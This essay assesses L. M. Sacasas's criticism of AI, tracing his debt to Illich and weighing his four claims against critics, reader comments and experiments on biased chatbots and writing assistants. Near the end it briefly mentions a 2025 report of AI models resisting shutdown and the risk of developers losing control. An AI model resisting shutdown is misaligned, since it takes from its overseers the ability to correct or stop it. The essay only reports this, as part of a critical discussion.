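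The Solidarity Hall comment includes a complaint as well as a credit. Its writer thinks Illich trusted nothing larger than a meal and conversation among friends, open to the stranger, and that admirers who "take to the internet and monetized platforms" have never truly heard him. The writer doesn't name Sacasas, but the description fits him. Sacasas answers part of the charge by not using a paywall and by arguing that email leaves readers free to ignore it. Still, Substack takes a share of what his patrons pay, and his list of 34,000 addresses is far larger than the gatherings the writer says Illich trusted. The complaint is weaker because its writer had just picked up a useful line of Weil's from the same platform.

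In one case Sacasas did get people to read the books. In the summer of 2020 he started a reading group on Illich for newsletter subscribers. According to his introduction to one of the resulting episodes, the group led to a series of conversations with people who had known Illich, including David Cayley, a Canadian broadcaster who has written a book about him. A reading group has less reach than an appearance on Klein's podcast, but its members were reading Illich for themselves and together, which is closer to what both Illich and Sacasas recommend than subscribing to a newsletter.

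Illich specialists have taken him seriously too. Madhu Suri Prakash and Dana Stuchul of Penn State University, who edit a journal of Illich studies, interviewed him for the Hope in Source episode on Illich, recorded in December 2020. They wanted to discuss Sacasas's work as "a sort of bridge or interlocutor" of Illich's thought, and asked about convivial tools and about schooling and inequality during the pandemic. They knew Illich well enough to notice a misreading, so their interest means more than general praise would. But an interview doesn't show, as a citation in a journal article would, that a scholar found one of his claims worth using or disputing. The word "bridge" suggests that they saw him as a guide to Illich more than as a theorist to be studied in his own right.

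The influence of his work in Gainesville is harder to trace. One commenter on Pressler's interview spent a lot of time at the Christian Study Center in college and was glad to find it "in good hands". That reader seems to have known the centre before the essays. He may influence students who attend classes there more deeply than he does most subscribers, but newsletter charts don't count those students.

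### Writers who share his sources

Other people have reached conclusions similar to Sacasas's from the same books. In *The Anti-conviviality of Generative AI*, Josh Brake applies a question from Illich's *Tools for Conviviality* (1973) to generative AI. He asks whether users control the tool or are controlled by it and, through it, by its creator. Sacasas might have written much the same essay. Writing in The Atlantic, Tyler Austin Harper has also drawn on Illich to argue against AI.

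The resemblance alone doesn't show that Sacasas influenced either one. Illich's *Tools for Conviviality* has been in circulation for half a century, and a writer worried about dependence on AI can find it without Sacasas's help. A case counts as influence only if the writer credits Sacasas, as Pressler does, or borrows a phrase of his that isn't in Illich, such as "manufactured inevitability".

A count of credits probably understates his influence, though nobody can say by how much. Someone who discovers Illich through the newsletter, reads the book and then writes about it will properly cite Illich, so the more fully Sacasas achieves his stated aim, the less often his name will appear.

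The growing public hostility to AI is similarly hard to attribute to Sacasas, since people can share it without having read him or Illich. In *Do Not Resign From Life*, he points to viral clips of crowds booing commencement speakers, and to a website on which a team led by the reporter Karen Hao maps organised efforts to resist AI. This is roughly what someone who wrote against manufactured inevitability would hope to see. But he writes about it as an observer and gives part of the credit to the companies, which had advertised their own product as a threat to human well-being.

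## His case about AI and the objections to it

Sacasas makes four main claims about AI: people don't have to adopt it, it is an environment and not a tool, it demoralises them, and its builders are continuing an old religious project. Few published critics name him, so some of the best objections come from readers' comments on his essays.

### Whether people have to adopt it

Sacasas was arguing against claims of technological inevitability long before ChatGPT. On The Frailest Thing he wrote about the "Borg Complex", named after the *Star Trek* aliens who announce that resistance is futile. Writers with the complex called doubters Luddites and predicted a grim future for anyone who held out. *Manufactured Inevitability and the Need for Courage* (2025) is about what companies do as well as how people talk about technology.

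Sacasas told Sam that Gmail had begun offering to summarise his conversations and finish his sentences, and that he had to search through the settings to turn this off. In a footnote to *Do Not Resign From Life*, he quotes a New Yorker writer whose sixth-grade daughter sees the prompt "Help me write" when she begins an essay on her school Chromebook. Neither Sacasas nor the girl had asked for AI. Companies put it in front of people who already depend on a product, then describe its spread as a natural force for which nobody is responsible. Sacasas objects above all to how this affects judgement, because someone who thinks a change is coming anyway has little reason to ask whether it would be good, or for whom.

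In a passage that a commenter at The Convivial Society quotes, Sacasas also finds it curious that people so sure that AI is inevitable use their wealth and power to impose it. This argument is weaker than it looks, because a company can believe that someone will sell AI to everyone and still spend heavily to be the one that does.

His own concession raises a harder problem for his argument. He told Sam that "you can't put genies back in the bottle" and cited the historian Thomas Hughes on technological momentum. Hughes held that a new system can still develop in several directions, but becomes hard to work without once people have built infrastructure around it. If so, a company that gets its product into enough schools and offices early can make its own prediction come true. Sacasas's claim still holds as a point about timing, since refusing is easiest at the start. But he doesn't address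 what readers would most like to know four years after ChatGPT appeared, which is how far along AI is and which uses are still open.

Some adoption is also voluntary. A commenter from health care wrote at The Convivial Society that clinicians are adopting AI scribes, which write their notes for them, faster and more willingly than they adopted electronic records. Sacasas has a good reply in an argument he takes from the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum, who thought computers had arrived just in time to save old bureaucratic institutions from having to change. An AI scribe does the record-keeping that doctors hate and leaves the requirement for it in place, but nobody manufactured the doctors' wish for relief.

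Another commenter doubted that individual acts of courage would achieve much. The commenter had watched colleagues reluctantly give in when they might have changed the administration's policy by acting together. The Chromebook example supports this doubt, because the girl dismisses each prompt and another appears, while her school could perhaps get them all removed.

### Whether careful use protects the user

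The first claim assumes that people can still choose. Sacasas argues in *Your AI Is Not a Tool* (June 2026) that choosing carefully how to use AI won't protect them. People can pick up a tool and put it down, but he says AI surrounds its users and changes them while they think they have stayed the same. He says society has run this experiment for nearly 20 years with smartphones and social media, which shaped "even the most vigilant and virtuous user". The reader at the company of 600,000 had told him that the teams using AI most carefully were losing the ability to tell a good option from a merely safe one.

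The distinction comes from Illich's later work. He decided that his early work was inadequate because the age of tools had given way to an age of systems around the middle of the twentieth century, but he never developed this idea at length. As Sacasas reads him, a person can't stand outside a system the way they can stand over a tool. In *Tools for Conviviality*, Illich had asked what tools allow people to do. By 1988 he wanted to study "what tools do to our perception rather than what we can do with them", and in the 1990s he argued that instruments designed to extend the senses had made the senses useless. He proposed a new asceticism, a disciplined recovery of the senses, which he thought friendship required.

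Sacasas wants to take up this unfinished project. He calls for an ascetical training of perception in place of media literacy, which mostly teaches people ideas about media. McLuhan wrote in a 1972 letter that ideas are easy to spread but new perception is hard to train. Sacasas doesn't describe any exercises. Going by his other essays, they might include finding one's way without a phone, or writing without a chatbot until that feels normal again.

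His main example of the mistake is Pope Leo XIV. In the encyclical *Magnifica humanitas*, Leo denied that technology is neutral, arguing that it comes to resemble the people who "devise, finance, regulate and use it". In *Should the Lion Lie Down With the Electric Lamb?* (2026), Barba-Kay replied that people who call technology neutral mean exactly this, that it is as good or bad as the people involved. He compared calling AI a valuable tool that requires vigilance to recommending cocaine with a pinch of salt. In his view, tools have a limited set of uses, but AI has as many as language does and, like a drug, changes how people choose.

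Barba-Kay is a little unfair. People who call a hammer neutral usually hold only its user responsible, while Leo's list begins with those who devise and finance a technology. A post on the University of Vienna's technology-studies blog found the passage close to that field's own thinking. But Leo's sentence traces a technology's effects to the character of the people behind it, so it doesn't cover changes that would happen even if all of them meant well.

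Sacasas's own evidence is mostly anecdotal. He also relies on *AI Can Change Your Mind Without You Noticing*, in which the newsletter writer Charley Johnson discusses two sets of experiments. In one, Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues had people write about issues such as the death penalty, some of them with an assistant whose autocomplete suggestions favoured one side. The abstract, reproduced in beSpacific's *Biased AI writing assistants shift users’ attitudes on societal issues; Synthetic Sources?*, reports that there were 2,582 participants in total and that their opinions moved towards the assistant's. According to Johnson, warning people beforehand made no difference, and even those who had accepted none of the suggestions moved. These results are close to what Sacasas says happens. However, the researchers measured opinions in a survey after the task, which can't show that the change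 lasted.

The other experiments fit his view less well. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave 1,372 people puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. Most could consult a chatbot, which the researchers had secretly instructed to give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting one to others. In the first experiment, people working alone got 45.8 percent right. Those with the chatbot got 71.0 percent right when it was accurate and 31.5 percent when it was wrong. People who consulted it accepted its wrong answers about four times in five, and access to it made people more confident.

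Sacasas writes that care is "beside the point", but in these experiments it helped. When researchers paid participants for correct answers and told them after each puzzle how they had done, participants rejected bad advice 42 percent of the time, up from 20 percent, according to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*. Care was not enough, though, because they still accepted bad advice more than half the time. Warnings don't always fail either, since *Warning people about the risk of AI error* found that they reduced the bias people picked up from an AI system.

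There is less evidence on longer-term effects. Imperial College London's *The Humanity Stat* cites a trial by André Barcaui in which 120 undergraduates studied either with ChatGPT or by traditional means. On a surprise test 45 days later, the ChatGPT group scored 57.5 percent and the other group 68.5 percent. The result supports the worry about lost learning, but it doesn't show that careful users lose as much as careless ones.

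A longtime reader commenting at The Convivial Society found a contradiction in the essay. The reader asked what training can do if AI deforms even vigilant people, and suggested that teaching people what to refuse and when is itself teaching them to use AI wisely.

The best reply is in a footnote to the essay. Pascal thought the Stoics were wrong to suppose that people can always do what they can do once, and Sacasas applies this to vigilance. Anyone can check a chatbot's answer carefully once, but few people can do it all day. A discipline of using AI less would demand less of them than staying alert whenever they use it. In Shaw and Nave's second experiment, people who consulted the chatbot no more than once did about as well as people without one, and its errors didn't lower their scores. But they had chosen to abstain, so they may already have differed from the rest, and they missed the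 benefit of the chatbot's accurate answers. With no time limit they got 51.5 percent right, while regular users got 80.0 percent right on the puzzles where the chatbot was accurate.

This reply answers the first question but not the second. Knowing when not to use AI is a kind of wise use, and Sacasas could say so without weakening his case.

Another commenter complained that "AI" covers everything from a small program that does one job on one computer to a chatbot that flatters its users. Sacasas can hardly disagree, since in *Do Not Resign From Life* he quotes the computer scientist Joanna Bryson on AI: "It is not unitary, and it does not act." His claim fits a chatbot built into someone's phone, email and office software much better than it fits the small program. But narrow systems can be harmful too. Shaw and Nave cite research on doctors who relied on AI during endoscopies and became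 worse at diagnosis when they worked without it.

Bryson's remark that AI does not act raises a further difficulty. The historian Leo Marx wrote in 2010 that "technology, as such, makes nothing happen", and that treating it as an agent relieves citizens of decisions they ought to make. Sacasas quotes him in a footnote and agrees that the word "technology" obscures who is responsible, though he gives material things more influence than Marx did. Schneider thanks Sacasas for the quotation in *Technology as "an all-purpose agent of change"*. Schneider's students talk about technology as a godlike force, and he fears that this makes them feel less powerful. He advises them to avoid the word and name particular systems.

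Schneider's warning applies to a sentence such as "AI works on us from the inside out", which is roughly what Sacasas writes, though Schneider isn't criticising him. In Sacasas's first claim, a company decided to put AI into Gmail. In his second, he leaves out the company and describes AI as acting on its own. The two claims are compatible because people build environments, as traffic engineers build the roads that then limit where everybody can walk. In both sets of experiments, the AI misled people because researchers had set it up to do so. Sacasas's case would be stronger if he continued to discuss the people who build these environments.

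### Whether people should go on doing what machines do better

In *Do Not Resign From Life*, also from June 2026, Sacasas writes that "the arc of AI bends toward demoralization". He quotes Clay Shirky, a vice-provost at New York University who is not a pessimist about technology. Shirky spent two years talking to professors about AI and noticed that they had begun to mention sadness. Sacasas thinks people lose satisfaction when they hand over to AI the activities that gave them a sense of accomplishment. People can also lose heart without using AI themselves. Marc Watkins, who writes about AI in universities, describes students who watch their classmates use it and wonder whether their own skills matter. Shirky and Watkins are well placed to observe this, but their observations don't show how common the feeling is.

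He answers them with the example of a bird, the swallow-tailed kite. Aircraft fly faster and farther than the kite, but it has no reason to stop flying, because it never flew to prove that it was unique. He argues that people, likewise, should think, write and make judgements because doing so makes them happy. He also told Sam that if his child drew a rough picture of the living room, he wouldn't tell her that she could have prompted an image generator.

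This argument holds up however capable AI becomes. Many defenders of human dignity look for something machines can't do, and have to give up their claim whenever a new model does it. The literary scholar Leif Weatherby calls this "remainder humanism", as Harper explains in The Atlantic's *There Is Already a Word for the Deep Moral Failures of AI* (2026). Sacasas avoids this problem by granting, for the sake of argument, that machines can think and use language. People kept playing chess after computers became unbeatable, which supports his argument. He still needs an account of what is good for human beings, as he admits in a footnote, but he offers only a sketch.

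The kite example doesn't involve earning a living, however. An illustrator whose clients switch to image generators can still draw for pleasure, but not for eight hours a day if she needs another job. Sacasas says that AI may impoverish people economically as well as psychologically, but he sets the economic question aside. He also notes that employers and others pressure people, sometimes coercively, to delegate their work. Advice to keep doing the work oneself is of limited use to people whose employers forbid it.

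He also says little about benefits to other people. Sacasas likes Chesterton's line that anything worth doing is worth doing badly, which suits a child's drawing but would be terrible advice for a surgeon. If an AI system diagnoses a disease more accurately than a doctor, the patient has a strong claim to the better diagnosis. Sacasas could reply that the good thing for a doctor to do is heal people by whatever means work best. That seems right, but it limits his argument to activities that are valuable partly for their own sake, and most jobs mix these with tasks that matter only for their results. Even where the argument applies, Transformer's *No, ChatGPT isn’t ‘making us stupid’* warns that it is getting harder to persuade people to use their own minds for something AI could do better.

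In Theopolis Institute's *Artificial Intelligence in the City of God*, Jonathan Barlow, a Presbyterian with a doctorate in historical theology, calls Sacasas "an astute Christian observer of technology". But he lists Sacasas's sentence about demoralisation among examples of an error he calls commensurability, which means measuring humans and machines on one scale. Barlow illustrates the error with a contest in May 2026 in which an intern sorted 12,924 packages in ten hours, 192 more than a humanoid robot. Anyone who takes that result as a defence of human worth will have to repeat the contest when the robot improves.

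This is almost exactly what Sacasas says about the kite. He reports that people are measuring themselves against machines and urges them to stop, so Barlow has mistaken his description of the problem for an example of it. Both men would base human worth on something other than performance, and Barlow also worries that people will hand over judgement and conscience until their own weaken.

Barlow and Sacasas disagree mainly about scale. Barlow thinks God means humanity to build a great city, which will need "more than unaided human intelligence", and he considers AI a gift from God for building it. He argues that in the Bible the wicked often develop a technology first and the faithful take it over, as the Israelites built the tabernacle with Egyptian plunder. Sacasas, who follows Illich on human scale, thinks the gift is the world people receive before they start improving it. Both men reject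 the contest, but neither's position follows from that, and Barlow's gives little help in deciding which technologies to refuse.

### Whether AI is a religious project

Sacasas's account of the ambitions behind AI is more theological than his case for the kite, which he makes without appealing to God. In The Convivial Society's *Apocalyptic AI* (2023), he draws on *The Religion of Technology* (1997) by the historian David Noble, who meant the title literally. Noble argued that technology and Christianity had developed together in the West and that religious hopes still drove engineers who had no religion. Noble's chapter on AI quotes researchers who hoped to move minds into machines or looked forward to a species that would replace humanity. The roboticist Hans Moravec imagined intelligence spreading outward from the sun until the whole universe could think.

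Sacasas adds that the Enlightenment kept Providence, Heaven and Grace under the names of Progress, Utopia and Technology. He calls the result a Christian heresy because it promises life after death while dropping divine grace and the resurrection of the body, though he also suggests "fan-fiction" may be a better term. He took much of this from The Frailest Thing's *Algorithms Who Art in Apps, Hallowed Be Thy Code* (2015), which was about algorithms. He could reuse it eight years later, which suggests that the argument depends very little on what AI can do.

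The historical part of Sacasas's case does not depend on Christian premises, and only the word "heresy" presupposes an orthodoxy. Writers at The Immanent Frame, a forum for scholars of religion, apply Noble's phrase to AI as a historical claim. New Savanna (2024) quotes the historian Thomas Moynihan, who finds a specifically Christian pattern in the expectations of both AI enthusiasts and people who fear AI.

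It is harder to say whether a critic of AI needs Christianity for the moral part of the argument. Harper, who calls himself "a not especially observant Presbyterian", argues in The Atlantic that Christian critics see more because they can say what a human being is. Secular critics tend to focus on measurable harms such as pollution and job losses. Even if those disappeared, he says, AI would still threaten to take over the most interesting parts of people's lives. He thinks critics don't have to be religious but do have to believe in some universal human nature.

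Sacasas's third claim meets that requirement without theology, since an atheist can believe that human beings flourish by using their abilities. His 2026 *Comment* essay, "AI as a Christian Heresy", is harder to separate from faith. By his own summary, it locates humanity in the capacity to receive existence as a gift, and a gift normally has a giver. He pointed out to Sam that Arendt, who wasn't religious, also spoke of a "gift from nowhere", but she would have struggled to say whom to thank for it.

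The fourth claim is weak because an idea's religious ancestry doesn't show whether it is true. Hopes and fears about superintelligence may well descend from Christian ones, but developers may still lose control of a powerful system, or somebody may use one to kill many people. In *Apocalyptic AI*, Sacasas says the danger is not "ultimately" a new alien intelligence but the end point of modernity's long hostility to the human person. In *Do Not Resign From Life*, he jokes that companies' talk of world-historical threats was bad marketing. He doesn't consider in either essay whether the warnings might be correct. Another Christian critique, Modern Reformation's *AI and Silicon Valley's Spirituality Without Religion*, does discuss a 2025 report of models resisting shutdown, and also calls innovation a gift of God.

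Schneider partly defends this silence. He thinks talk of rogue AI can distract people from arms races and exploited workers, and that the greatest danger is that people will lose the ability to govern themselves. But he adds that nobody should ignore existential risk, and that any serious attempt to keep powerful systems under control would depend on that same ability.

*Apocalyptic AI* even contains the start of an argument for caution, in an exchange it quotes from a 1972 conference. The philosopher Hans Jonas told Arendt that since people don't know what is ultimately good, they should at least avoid bringing about "eschatological situations", by which he meant final and irreversible ones. She agreed. This principle would be a reason to hold back from dangerous AI whether or not God exists, and it doesn't require a confident forecast of what AI will do. Sacasas doesn't comment on the exchange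 and goes on to a passage by Wendell Berry.
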